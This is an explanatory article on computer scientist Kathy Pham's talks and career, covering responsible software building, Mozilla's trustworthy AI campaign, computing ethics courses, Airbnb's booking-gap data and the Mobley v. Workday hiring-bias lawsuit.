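# Kathy Pham's public talks and interviews on trustworthy AI and public-interest technology

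## Kathy Pham's career and the record of the talks

Kathy Pham is a Vietnamese American computer scientist and product manager who teaches at Harvard. She has worked for Google, IBM, Mozilla, the business software company Workday and several parts of the US federal government. Since 2018 she has argued in talks, interviews and articles that the people who build software are responsible for what it does to society. Her audiences have included software engineers, graduating students and human resources departments.

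She made this case as an academic fellow in 2018, while working for a non-profit in 2021, and by 2024 as a vice president at a company that sells AI. A fellow and a vendor's vice president do not have the same freedom to criticise the industry, so it matters which post she held when she gave each talk.

### From Google to government

Georgia Tech's *Kathy Pham, B.S. CS '07, M.S. CS '09* gives the years of her two computer science degrees there; she also studied at Supélec, an engineering school in Metz, France. In *Harvard Commencement Speech 2019, Technology and Responsibility*, an address to graduates of the Harvard Extension School, Pham (2019) described starting out in healthcare software, leading a small team at Google Health, a product that Google has since closed. She said she then planned storage and retrieval capacity for Google Search, and later worked on hospital data warehouses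 at IBM.

Other biographies place Pham's work at IBM before her work at Google. The address is consistent with that order, because she then describes leaving Google in 2014 for a government job. Either she worked at Google twice or the speech is not strictly chronological.

Pham's government job was at the United States Digital Service, a technology unit in the Executive Office of the President. The Obama administration set it up in August 2014 in response to problems with HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Pham was a founding member on the product and engineering side, and the 2019 address mentions projects with the departments of Veterans Affairs, Defense, Education, and Health and Human Services, among others. She had a long connection with the unit, and Harvard Kennedy School credits her with service under three presidential administrations. In January 2025 the second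 Trump administration reorganised the unit around its Department of Government Efficiency, so the agency Pham describes in her earlier talks no longer exists in the same form. She has since launched an oral history of it, United States Digital Service Origins.

### Harvard, Mozilla and the regulators

Pham's talks begin with her fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre. She joined in 2017 and founded its Ethical Tech Working Group with Mary Gray, a Microsoft researcher with a background in anthropology. Berkman Klein Center's *Honoring All Expertise* lists her research subject for the year as AI and the responsibility of engineers "when writing code and shipping products". In 2018 she took part in Assembly, a programme the centre ran with the MIT Media Lab, and co-founded a project there called ai-in-the-loop. A "human in the loop" is a person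 who supervises or corrects an automated system; the project reversed the phrase to explore how AI could fit into people's lives.

Pham created and still teaches a course called Product Management and Society at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government. In *Kathy Pham, CS 07, MS CS 09*, a profile for Georgia Tech's alumni association, Freund traces the course to what Pham saw in a decade of building technology, including unintended outcomes.

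Her work for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, overlapped with the Harvard posts. She became a Mozilla fellow in 2018 and helped lead the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a grant competition for bringing ethics into computing courses. In 2020 she co-founded an incubator for start-ups, first called Fix the Internet and later Mozilla Builders.

In 2021 Pham returned to government as a deputy chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law and can take companies to court. In All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, she lists the creation of the commission's first Office of Technology among her career steps. In 2023 she became the first executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee, which only advises the president. The committee grew out of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020,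 and the Commerce Department dates its first 27 appointments to 2022, with members from universities, industry, non-profits and civil society. Pham has also worked for companies affected by the work of both bodies.

### Workday and after

Workday sells software that employers use for hiring, payroll and expenses. Pham was its vice president of AI, though her exact title varied slightly between biographies. According to Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task* (2024), her job included assessing the risk and efficacy of applying AI to a given function, at a time when more and more laws covered AI in hiring. She also represented the company in public. Workday credits her with co-creating its AI Masterclass, co-hosting its podcast on the future of work and serving as its first "AI ambassador". Her statements from this period therefore draw on first-hand knowledge of how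 a large vendor decides what to automate, but they also come from someone whose job included representing that vendor. She still held the post in June 2025, when TEDxNewEngland's *Kathy Pham* advertised a forthcoming talk.

Pham now runs Agents of Purpose, a lab she founded to study human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. It is unclear whether she also still works at Revive, where she became head of AI after Workday. Two Harvard profiles online in November 2026 conflict. The Kennedy School lists Revive among her past posts, while the Berkman Klein Center says she is "currently" leading Revive's AI work across human resources, finance and healthcare. *Kathy Pham*, a speaker biography from Mind the Product, an organisation for product managers, also described the post as current in August 2026. The Kennedy School profile is probably newer, since it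 mentions a book in progress and a framework that the Berkman Klein profile does not. All three sources would be consistent if she left in the autumn, but none gives a leaving date.

### Public-interest technology

Harvard Kennedy School describes Pham as a mentor to students who want careers in "public-interest technology" but does not define the term. It means technology work intended to serve the public, whether the employer is a government, a non-profit, a university or a company. The software can be of any kind, so a website where veterans apply for healthcare qualifies even if it contains no AI.

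The Digital Service is the clearest case of public-interest technology in Pham's career. Her time at the Federal Trade Commission also fits, although a regulator serves the public mainly by investigating and enforcing, and rarely builds things that people use. Workday is harder to classify because employers buy its software, but job applicants and staff are also affected by it. Whether the label fits would depend on how well the software serves these people, who did not choose it. The definition does not settle such cases, and a company can freely apply the phrase to itself.

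### Mozilla's trustworthy AI agenda

"Trustworthy AI" has a more exact meaning here because Mozilla defined it. *Trustworthy AI*, from Mozilla's annual festival, MozFest, requires that human agency be central to how people build and use AI, and that corporate accountability be "real and enforced". Mozilla borrowed the term from the European Union's expert group on AI.

The definition was part of a campaign that Mozilla had been planning for about two years. Mozilla had concentrated on web standards and a browser in its early days, and it explained the new focus by saying that data, algorithms and sensors now define computing as the web once did. Its *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (December 2020) objected, among other things, that only a handful of companies had the resources to build AI and that developers often got their data by invasive means.

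Of the paper's two principles, agency applies during design, when developers are supposed to consider privacy, transparency and well-being. Accountability applies after a system has discriminated against people, abused their data or put them in danger, when someone has to hold the company responsible. Mozilla wanted both because it expected harms and bad actors to persist however careful the design. Accountability is easier for outsiders to check, because fines and court orders leave a public record, while a company's claim that it designed a product "with agency in mind" is hard to disprove.

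Mozilla defined AI very broadly, including everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex learning systems, along with the people who maintain them. This definition fits Pham's earlier talks, which deal largely with search rankings, news feeds and risk scores. Readers who equate AI with chatbots may otherwise wonder how those talks relate to AI.

In February 2024 Mozilla took stock. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, reviewed four areas of work:

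- **Norms.** Who develops AI, how they learn to do it and what the industry regards as good practice.
- **Products.** Tools and services that put the principles into effect. Mozilla had invested $30 million in a start-up, Mozilla.ai, in 2023.
- **Consumers.** Public demand for better products. Mozilla counted more than 500,000 people mobilised by its campaigns since 2021.
- **Policy.** Regulation and incentives, including Mozilla's lobbying on the EU's AI Act.

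Surman and colleagues concluded that trustworthy products existed but had not reached the mainstream, and that consumers who cared about the issue still had few real alternatives. They gave more weight to open-source AI in the update because outsiders can inspect and modify what a company publishes, but they did not treat openness as sufficient. They cited Mistral 7B, a French model released in 2023 without content filters, from which users could obtain instructions for making bombs. Mozilla has a stake in this argument because it builds and funds open-source AI in competition with the large companies it criticises.

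Pham's Mozilla work falls mainly under norms, where Surman and colleagues place the computing challenge. The incubator backed new companies, so it belongs under products. Her policy experience came from her government posts. Pham did not co-write the 2024 update, which has five authors, and its wording should not be attributed to her, even where she uses the same terms, such as agency and accountability.

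### The talks and what survives of them

*Featured Speaking + Writing + Press*, on Pham's own website, lists about twenty appearances and publications, most without dates. They include two talks at the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing and one at Fortune's Brainstorm AI. The Berkman Klein Center's list has dates, but they can be late. It dates Mozilla's announcement of the computing challenge to 25 October 2018, about two weeks after Mozilla's own post. It also includes several events without specifying Pham's role, such as a 2021 discussion of how to govern social media platforms.

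The Berkman Klein Center (2018) keeps audio and video of the 2018 lunchtime event at Harvard but lists no transcript. Later that year Pham gave a talk and joined a panel at QCon New York, a conference for senior software developers. InfoQ's *Ethics in Computing, from Academia to Industry* summarises the talk in two sentences, and InfoQ's *Ethics in Computing Panel* summarises the panel in one. Mind the Product's *Product, Society, and Ethics by Kathy Pham* (2019) is the organiser's summary of her keynote in San Francisco.

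The record of the Product Thinking Podcast episode *Building Responsible Products with Kathy Pham* (2021) consists of an introduction and a list of topics with timestamps. Two later podcast episodes date from Pham's time at Workday. One is for SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Workday's *HR Happy Hour Podcast* describes the other, in which Pham appeared with a Workday colleague at the company's own conference.

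| Date | Venue | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2018 | Berkman Klein Center, "Honoring All Expertise" | Short talks by nine speakers | Audio and video |
| 2018 | QCon New York, "Ethics in Computing, from Academia to Industry" | Conference talk | Recording; InfoQ summary |
| 2018 | QCon New York, "Ethics in Computing" | Panel | InfoQ summary |
| May 2019 | Fast Company, on computer science degrees | Opinion piece | Article |
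| 30 May 2019 | Harvard Extension School | Commencement address | Full text |
| 2019 | Mind the Product, San Francisco | Keynote | Organiser's summary |
| 2020 | Harvard Kennedy School | Class Day lecture | Mention in her Harvard Kennedy School profile |
| 23 June 2021 | Product Thinking Podcast | Interview | Episode and show notes |
| February 2024 | Reuters, "At tech companies, let's share the reins" | Opinion piece | Article |
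| February 2024 | Fortune, on the "Summer Camp Test" | Opinion piece | Article |
| 10 May 2024 | Tech Brew | Interview | Article |
| Undated, Workday period | SHRM, AI+HI podcast | Interview | Show notes |
| Undated, Workday period | HR Happy Hour, at Workday Rising | Joint interview | Workday summary |
| Undated, Workday period | All Tech Is Human | Written interview | Full text |
| 2025 | TEDxNewEngland, "Purposeful Agency" | Talk | Advance listing |
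| 7 October, probably 2026 | Mind the Product, Chicago | Conference talk | Speaker biography |

The only written records of several of these talks are summaries, which limits what anyone can attribute to Pham word for word. A summary is decent evidence that she raised a subject, but poor evidence of how strongly she put a claim or what exceptions she allowed, and the wording may be the organiser's. Workday's summary needs particular care because the company was describing its own executives at its own event.

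The most reliable sources are the commencement address, the All Tech Is Human interview and the opinion pieces, because they give Pham's own words. She posted the text of the address herself, and it may differ slightly from what the graduates heard. The record of her first two years of speaking on the subject depends heavily on this address, because it is the only talk from those years with a full published text. For the latest talks, the advance notice for "Purposeful Agency" gives only a title and a biography, and the Chicago listing lacks even a title. Evidence of her recent views therefore has to come from her articles and interviews.

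## How harm enters deployed systems and who should answer for it

Pham gave her fullest account of how software ends up harming people in the commencement address of 30 May 2019. In her Mind the Product keynote that year, she applied the argument to a product team's daily work.

### The argument of the commencement address

Pham's argument starts from the power developers hold. She told the graduates that developers at large technology companies write the algorithms that influence which news people read, developers at banks write code that determines who is eligible for a mortgage, and developers at insurance companies build systems that set the price of a policy. She summed this up as "With Great Code Comes Great Responsibility", a line she admitted having debated.

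Pham then described how the industry uses that power. She said teams often start from "what's possible?" rather than "what's responsible?", and companies pay more attention to user growth and engagement than to effects on society. She attributed this to the excitement of building new things and an industry that prizes speed and scale, not to malice. People who write excellent code, she said, may also be poorly equipped to judge how it will affect privacy, safety or equality.

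Pham then argued that because code is easy to copy, it can spread to uses its authors never considered. She concluded that developers must test for the ways society will use a product, including unintended ways, as well as for bugs and security holes.

Developers can't write a test for a use that nobody has imagined. Pham partly addressed this problem by asking them to "manage" unintended uses too, which implies a duty that continues after release. She also wanted them to watch people. Her two children, both then under three, kept finding unintended uses for toys, and she said adults do the same with technology.

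### Pacemakers, search results and punch cards

The pacemaker example came from a professor who taught Pham the programming language C. In C, a mistake can make a program try to access memory it isn't allowed to use. This causes a segmentation fault, or "segfault", which usually crashes the program. The professor asked the class not to write the segfault that would stop the professor's pacemaker. Until then, Pham had been making video games and changing the colours of websites, where a crash does little harm.

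A segfault in a pacemaker is fairly easy to test for, because everyone agrees that a stopped pacemaker is a failure and a programmer can often reproduce the crash. Most of the social harms in the address are harder to test for, because someone must first decide what counts as harm. A recommendation algorithm that spreads anti-vaccine rhetoric may be running exactly as its developers wrote it, and the people who enjoy the material will not report a fault. The pacemaker example therefore shows how serious software failures can be but gives little help with testing for social harms.

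Pham's examples from her own career involve different kinds of failure. She said Google Health closed partly because it did not reflect what patients and caretakers needed. This misunderstanding damaged the product itself, which gave Google a commercial reason to care. Pham said Google Search had done a great deal of good, but that its personalised results can also "propagate inequalities and promote bias". A search engine can do this and still keep its users, so the company may feel no commercial pressure to correct it.

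While working on hospital data warehouses at IBM, Pham learned that the company's technology had supported the Holocaust. That technology had collected data, as her own systems did, and she saw how easily someone could repurpose her work. A database that finds every patient with a given illness could also find every member of a persecuted group.

The history fits her point about unforeseen copying less well. IBM's German subsidiary leased its punch-card machines, so it stayed in contact with its customers and had some opportunity to learn what the machines were for. In such cases, the managers who keep supplying a customer bear more responsibility than the engineers who designed the machine.

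In her graduation speech, Pham accepted some of the blame for the industry's habits. After criticising its devotion to speed and scale, she said, "I am responsible for building some of this culture in industry". She later said that the developers of news feeds and search rankings had not fully anticipated how bad actors could hijack them, and included herself among those who had contributed to that culture. But earlier in the speech she had described her work on Search as capacity planning, which is a different job from deciding how results rank, and she named no particular decision that she regretted. Her admission was candid for a graduation speech, but blame for a culture is hard to act on because it doesn't identify who should fix what.

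Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech* includes Pham's clearest example of a company that did not know its users. In 2017 people posted anti-Muslim hatred on Facebook in Myanmar before and after state-led violence that displaced 700,000 Rohingya. Facebook later faced criticism for its slow response. Pham said the company had not known that Facebook was the main news source for many people there. It could have learned this through a modest amount of local research, without having to predict the violence. Better testing cannot show whether the company would have spent more on moderation if it had known.

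### Questions for product teams

In the keynote Pham complained that nobody was answering for unethical or poor product decisions. Companies were still releasing harmful products, she said, at the cost of consumers' trust and sometimes of lives. According to Mind the Product, she put several questions to the audience:

- Do teams truly understand the community they are building for?
- Where and how do they store data?
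- If a product is "cool", how does it mine information about its users, and who is responsible for it?
- What can anyone do about failed or badly designed services that raise problems of human rights and justice?

A competent team can answer the question about data storage in an afternoon, but the question of who is responsible can go unanswered for years because engineers, lawyers and executives can each blame the others.

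Pham organised her advice around three claims, the first being that tech ethics is not new. The IBM story in the address supports this and weakens the common excuse that a harm was not foreseen. Hendrix (2022), in *Critical Perspectives on Ethics in Technology*, interviewed Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar who studies government algorithms. Green noted how often Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, has apologised for a harm and said that he did not foresee it. Green argued that because the point of engineering is to benefit people, assessing how they will use a tool should be central to the work. Pham takes a similar view of testing.

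Her second claim was that power lies with the builders. She acknowledged that company hierarchies exist, but said a product team has real power because it can ask about the effects on society. She suggested using routines that teams already have, such as the "standup", a short daily meeting about progress that many software teams hold. Pham wanted people to use it to raise questions about the team's metrics that nobody was asking.

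She gave the same advice for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. If one version is less secure, the test exposes some users to a risk they did not choose. A test can also put one group at a disadvantage while the average improves. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of a sign-up form, including 100 blind people who use screen readers. With the old form, 800 people finish, including 80 of the blind users. With the new one, 850 finish but only 40 of the blind users do, so a team that looks only at the total will release the new form.

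To notice the problem, the team has to know which users belong to which group, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Pham advised calling in experts when the numbers become worrying. This was part of her third claim, that companies should honour expertise, which led her to discuss Airbnb.

### Airbnb's booking gap

Pham praised Airbnb for responding to racism on its platform in 2016 with a permanent product team to fight bias, though she thought it unfortunate that companies needed such teams. Airbnb has since published figures that can be used to partly check how this example turned out.

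Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares how often US guests of different perceived races get a confirmed booking after they click "Reserve". In 2021 guests perceived to be Black succeeded 91.4 per cent of the time and guests perceived to be white 94.1 per cent. By 2023 the rates were 94.8 and 96.2 per cent, so the gap narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The rates for all other groups rose from a little over 93 per cent to almost 96 per cent. Airbnb's web page on the project, *2024 update* (2024), still lists this report as the latest.

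The improvement looks smaller when comparing how often guests failed to get a booking. In 2021, guests perceived to be Black failed 8.6 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent more often than guests perceived to be white. In 2023, they failed 5.2 per cent of the time, still about 37 per cent more often. Much of the gap narrowed because guests in every group failed less often.

The changes behind these figures show how a product can disadvantage people even when none of its code mentions race. Instant Book lets a guest reserve a home without the host's approval, which removes one opportunity to discriminate. But some hosts allowed it only for guests whose past stays had all earned a recommendation. Airbnb had found in 2022 that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and that guests without reviews had less success in booking. The company broadened its definition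 of a good track record and made it easier for people who travel with the main guest to earn reviews. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered.

These figures support Pham's advice to measure outcomes by group and to give specialists a lasting job. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the specialists, because Airbnb attributes it to several changes and offers no comparison group. The measuring tool dates from 2020, so there is no equivalent figure for the years before the team existed. The booking rate also excludes anyone who gave up before clicking "Reserve".

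### How much power builders have

The claim about builders' power is the weakest part of Pham's argument. Engineers and product managers decide much of how a product works, including its default settings and the data it collects. They seldom decide whether the company will sell it, who may buy it or how executives will measure success. If the company judges and promotes a team by engagement, its members have to weigh any harm raised at the morning meeting against their own promotions. In the keynote, Pham quoted an earlier speaker, Mariah Hay, who had promised not to let her product "be weaponized", but many product managers would lack the authority to keep that promise.

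Some of the criticism comes from Pham's own circle. Green edited a collection of essays from the Ethical Tech Working Group, which she co-founded, and wrote its introduction, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. He told Hendrix that ethics efforts tend to focus on individual engineers' design decisions rather than the wider forces that shape what a company does. In his view, companies hire ethics researchers and then absorb their work into ordinary business practice. They will do what is relatively easy but will not change their business models. He added that talk of ethics often serves to head off regulation by presenting a political problem as one that better engineering or an internal checklist can solve.

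Green's main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She pushed for more critical research and for changes to products, and came into serious conflict with the company. One dispute doesn't show how often such efforts fail, and quiet successes rarely make the news. But Gebru was a senior researcher whose job was to raise such concerns, and an engineer who raises them at a team meeting has less standing than she did.

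A product team at Airbnb did change outcomes, but Laura Murphy, who has worked with the company on discrimination since 2016, credits commitment "from the highest levels of the company", along with dedicated staff and resources. Murphy also calls the work good for business, which is plausible because Airbnb earns money when a booking succeeds. We can therefore learn little from this case about what a team can do when the fix would reduce the company's revenue.

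Green rejects the defence "I'm just an engineer", partly because many developers build a system for a particular company or agency and know well what it is for. They can still decide whether to support that use. Pham has a sound point if she means that builders are responsible for such choices. The keynote's stronger claim, that builders hold the real power, does not follow.

Pham has sometimes placed responsibility on the company rather than on builders. She told Georgia Tech, in comments about social media, that "a company has to figure out where it stands" on racist content, and that a team already in crisis is badly placed to have that debate. Setting such a policy is a job for executives, who may still choose badly if nobody outside the company can hold them to account.

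### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

The best reply to the objection is that the law can give builders some of the power they lack. Pham came close to making this argument in 2019, when she told the graduates that government needs to understand how technology is built as well as what it does, partly so that it can deal with private companies "in an informed way". Two years later she joined the Federal Trade Commission.

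Erie Meyer, then the FTC's chief technologist, said at one of the agency's privacy events that it was moving away from a "legalistic approach" to the abuse of data. Digiday reported that Meyer planned to involve product managers, designers, privacy engineers and financial analysts in investigations. The FTC later assigned its new Office of Technology to support investigations and legal actions.

People who have built products know which records to ask a company for. A lawyer might check whether the company's privacy policy was accurate. A former product manager would also want the A/B test results, the metrics that executives saw and the designs that the team rejected. These records can show whether the company knew that a feature misled people and released it anyway. Any written answers to the questions Pham wanted teams to raise in their daily meetings would be useful evidence too.

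The prospect of an investigation also gives an employee with doubts about a feature a stronger argument. Executives may not agree that the feature is unethical, but if it may be illegal, the company itself is at risk. This partly answers Green's objection, because it makes harm to the public a business problem.

This is only a partial solution, because enforcement depends on who runs the agency. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the commission under the second Trump administration, told The Record that he was "not trying to write rules to remake the economy". By then he had focused privacy work largely on children's data and data breaches, and had started no new cases against data brokers. Companies can also influence the rules. Green told Hendrix that Microsoft supported a facial recognition law in Washington State that was much weaker than civil rights groups wanted.

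### Who answers for hiring software

Rejected job applicants, as well as regulators, can take a company to court. Under US discrimination law, applicants do not always have to prove intent. They can instead claim "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever its purpose. This matters for software because applicants can rarely find out what its developers intended. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal civil rights enforcers in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory. Private lawsuits have become more important as a result.

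*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker of a hiring tool is responsible for its results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company on 21 February 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Pham was Workday's vice president of AI by May 2024 and still held the post in June 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate impact claims proceed, and that Workday denied the allegations the next month. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it might be an agent of employers who had delegated candidate screening to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025 she provisionally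 allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, reasoning that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists another ruling from that month, which lets Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored,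 sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, and both motions are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027.

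## Who should build technology: teaching, hiring and public service

Pham wants to change who builds software and what those people know, and she has pursued this through university courses, company hiring and government work. Her remedy starts earlier than lawsuits and investigations, which usually begin after a product has reached the people it may harm.

### Engineers and everyone else

The Ethical Tech Working Group presented the idea at its lunchtime event "Honoring All Expertise" on 17 April 2018. The Berkman Klein Center advertised perspectives from computer science, critical race and gender studies, design, ethnography, history, law, political science and philosophy. The nine speakers included Doaa Abu-Elyounes, a lawyer who had worked at Israel's Supreme Court and was studying risk scores in criminal justice; Joanne Cheung, an artist training as an architect; and Luke Stark, who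 studied how apps and social media use psychological techniques. Only Pham's biography described a career building commercial software.

Pham thought software companies valued only one kind of expertise, engineering. In her 2019 Fast Company article *Want to fix big tech?*, she wrote that the industry sorts its staff into "Eng or Non-Eng", from hiring databases to the way leaders identify their employees. She said this division creates a hierarchy in which engineers' opinions overshadow those of designers and people trained in the humanities.

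Pham argues on practical grounds that social science should be treated as equal to engineering. An engineer can measure how well a lending model predicts who will repay, but recognising that the loan records reflect decades of discrimination takes other knowledge. Treating the fields as equals doesn't settle who decides when the engineer and the sociologist disagree, and most of what a company does about harm depends on who decides.

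Pham traced the hierarchy back to universities. According to InfoQ's abstract of her 2018 QCon talk, students learn to write efficient, scalable code, and employers' performance reviews then reward the same skills. On a panel at the conference, which InfoQ recorded, she said, "What a good engineer is maybe is something we should rethink as well". The Fast Company article proposed changing the required classes for a computer science degree, and in it Pham argued for treating computer science and social science as "compatible, and not mutually exclusive". The talk's point about performance reviews suggests that new classes will not be enough unless employers also change what they reward.

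### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Pham was already helping to run a competition to change the classes. In October 2018, Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* offered US colleges up to $3.5 million, funded by Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The funders wanted professors to put ethics into existing technical courses. Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network argued that making ethics optional teaches students to see it as an afterthought.

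The competition had two stages. Winners of the first received up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot an idea, and the second offered up to $200,000 each to spread the most promising ones. In April 2019 Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* named 17 first-stage projects. They were spread over 13 states, in computing programmes with between 87 and 3,650 students, and Mozilla described what each one planned:

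- Georgia Tech would have students act out the arrival of a new technology, such as facial recognition, in a community.
- The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, would set up "red teams" to look for social harms in other students' projects.
- Columbia would write an "ethical companion" to a standard textbook, with its own problem sets.
- The University of Utah and its partners would teach bitcoin mining algorithms together with the energy they consume.

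Pham stressed that the winners would publish their materials for other universities to adapt. Harvard, where she taught, was among the winners. The 19 outside judges who chose the winners included Mary Gray, with whom Pham had founded the working group.

Mozilla's figures for the programme's reach are large but hard to reconcile. In November 2022 the Mozilla Foundation credited the first grantees with more than 100 classes and 15,000 students, yet its entry for Berkeley alone gives a total of 20,000. Mozilla now counts 64,211 students in the United States, Kenya, India and South Africa. It renamed the programme the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2023 to bring in other disciplines, and nine more US universities joined in 2026. The student figures count people who took a class and don't show whether they build software differently.

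### What ethics modules change

Early evaluations mostly measured whether students liked the teaching. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), a report on Harvard's pilot, showed that more than 80 per cent of students in each course found the ethics sessions interesting.

*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to measure changes in attitude. The challenge funded the study, which covered five courses at Northeastern University in autumn 2021. Each module took one or two 100-minute classes. In the AI course, students worked through dilemmas for self-driving cars, listed the people a car might affect and looked for sources of bias in automated decisions. In a machine learning course, they played an online game in which they tried to design a fair hiring procedure.

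Before and after the module, students rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also answered a check question about how sure they had been, before university, that they wanted to study computing. The module could not change that, so any change in their answers would suggest noise in the survey.

| Statement, shortened | Mean before | Mean after |
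|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to work with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

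The answer to the check question rose by 0.08, as much as support for considering moral implications. When Kopec and colleagues compared the other changes with the change on the check question, only two remained statistically significant. Students had become more likely to see values throughout the design process and less likely to treat the law as the limit of morality. The study had no control group and had usable paired answers from only 189 of the 431 students enrolled.

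The statement about other disciplines is the closest to Pham's own argument, and students' agreement with it barely changed. But 61 per cent of them had already chosen the strongest possible agreement before the module began, which left little room for improvement. This is a problem for her diagnosis as well as for the teaching. If most computing students already accept that they need other experts, at least in survey answers, then the hierarchy she describes must be due in good part to what happens after they are hired.

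Other studies also find real but limited effects. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies by Horton and colleagues, who found that a single module made first-year students more interested in ethics and more confident about handling ethical problems. Adding more modules in the same term did not raise their confidence further. Scores fell between terms and recovered after another module, which is an argument for spreading ethics across a whole degree.

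*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had taken ethics courses scored higher on "personal effectiveness" and "system responsiveness", two traits the index measures. The courses seemed less successful at teaching students to value diverse perspectives. Students who choose an ethics course may already differ from those who don't. The students surveyed still rated technical training as more important.

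Abdalla and colleagues' own survey comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it asked 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from universities that taught some computing ethics. Of the listed considerations, they ranked pay highest and ethical concerns lowest. Among those who had applied to a company linked to a practice that worried them, only 55 per cent said knowing about the company's conduct made them less likely to apply. Many mentioned the poor job market, or said someone else would take the job anyway.

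The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show what effect the ethics teaching had. Thirty per cent of respondents were concerned about military uses of their work, but on average they guessed that only 17 per cent of their field felt the same. Pham advises raising awkward questions at team meetings, but engineers who expect to be alone in their concern have a reason to keep quiet.

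Nobody has yet shown that these courses lead to better products. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (November 2026) still listed as an open question whether students in theory courses carry ethical reasoning into their later technical work.

### Blind spots and the people on the team

In *At tech companies, let's share the reins* (February 2024), Pham stood by her Fast Company argument but accepted that teaching works slowly and wrote that companies could not wait for new curricula. She said the people building AI came overwhelmingly from computer science, software engineering and machine learning, and were overlooking problems that cognitive scientists and media theorists had to confront after release.

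She had said on the Product Thinking Podcast in 2021 that when builders have blind spots, they put existing problems into the code and spread them. The 2024 article gives the example of an engineer who asks a colleague whether it is all right to store gender as a Boolean, a data type with only two possible values.

Suppose a clinic's booking system does this. Patients who fit neither option must choose a wrong one or give up. Monthly reports, insurance forms and perhaps a model trained on the records then start to depend on the two values. To add a third option later, the clinic must change all of these, and it still cannot find out what earlier patients would have answered. Pham's warning on the podcast that "the moment something is built it's really hard to reverse" applies to the data as much as to the code. For the same reason, she wanted teams to plan for security and accessibility from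 the beginning.

Pham wrote that a simple conversation with a lawyer or social scientist can prevent bias and the need for a later audit. Such a conversation can catch a flaw like the Boolean, which anyone who knows the issue can see in the design. Teams also need audits, because conversations are much less likely to catch harms that appear only in use. Airbnb's rule about guests' past reviews, for example, looked neutral, and the company needed booking data to learn whom the rule disadvantaged.

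Users can reveal some of what a team has missed. On the podcast, Pham advised product managers to listen to unwelcome feedback rather than tell users they are wrong. This is sensible even when a user has misunderstood the product, since the misunderstanding is information about the design. But feedback leaves out people who gave up on the product without complaining, and people who are affected by it but never use it.

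The podcast also covered what to do when a crisis occurs in a country that nobody on the team is from. Pham discussed global inclusion with Chenai Chair, Wiebke Toussaint and Temi Popo on a Mozilla panel at Women in AI Ethics' *Rethink AI* summit, held on 25 May, probably in 2021. The Mozilla Foundation published one remark from the panel, Toussaint's call for "less magical thinking around AI".

In the 2024 article Pham added "harms of omission", meaning useful things that nobody builds because the team doesn't know they are needed. Her late father drove a truck, and she asked how many of the engineers trying to streamline trucking had spoken to truckers. She praised Kiazi Bora, a Tanzanian app whose creators started with East African women's poor access to farming knowledge and then built a chatbot to address it. She contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic enlarging their models' context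 windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) without a clear objective. This contrast is less convincing, because a model that can read a whole contract or code base has many uses, and its makers don't need to name them all in advance.

Pham cited Airbnb's work with Laura Murphy and Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use, set up in 2018, as models of good practice. She disclosed that she had sat on the Salesforce office's first advisory board. She also praised Workday's responsible AI team while she was a vice president there, although the article carried a note that the opinions were her own. These examples show that companies can organise themselves in this way, but Pham gave no figures on the results.

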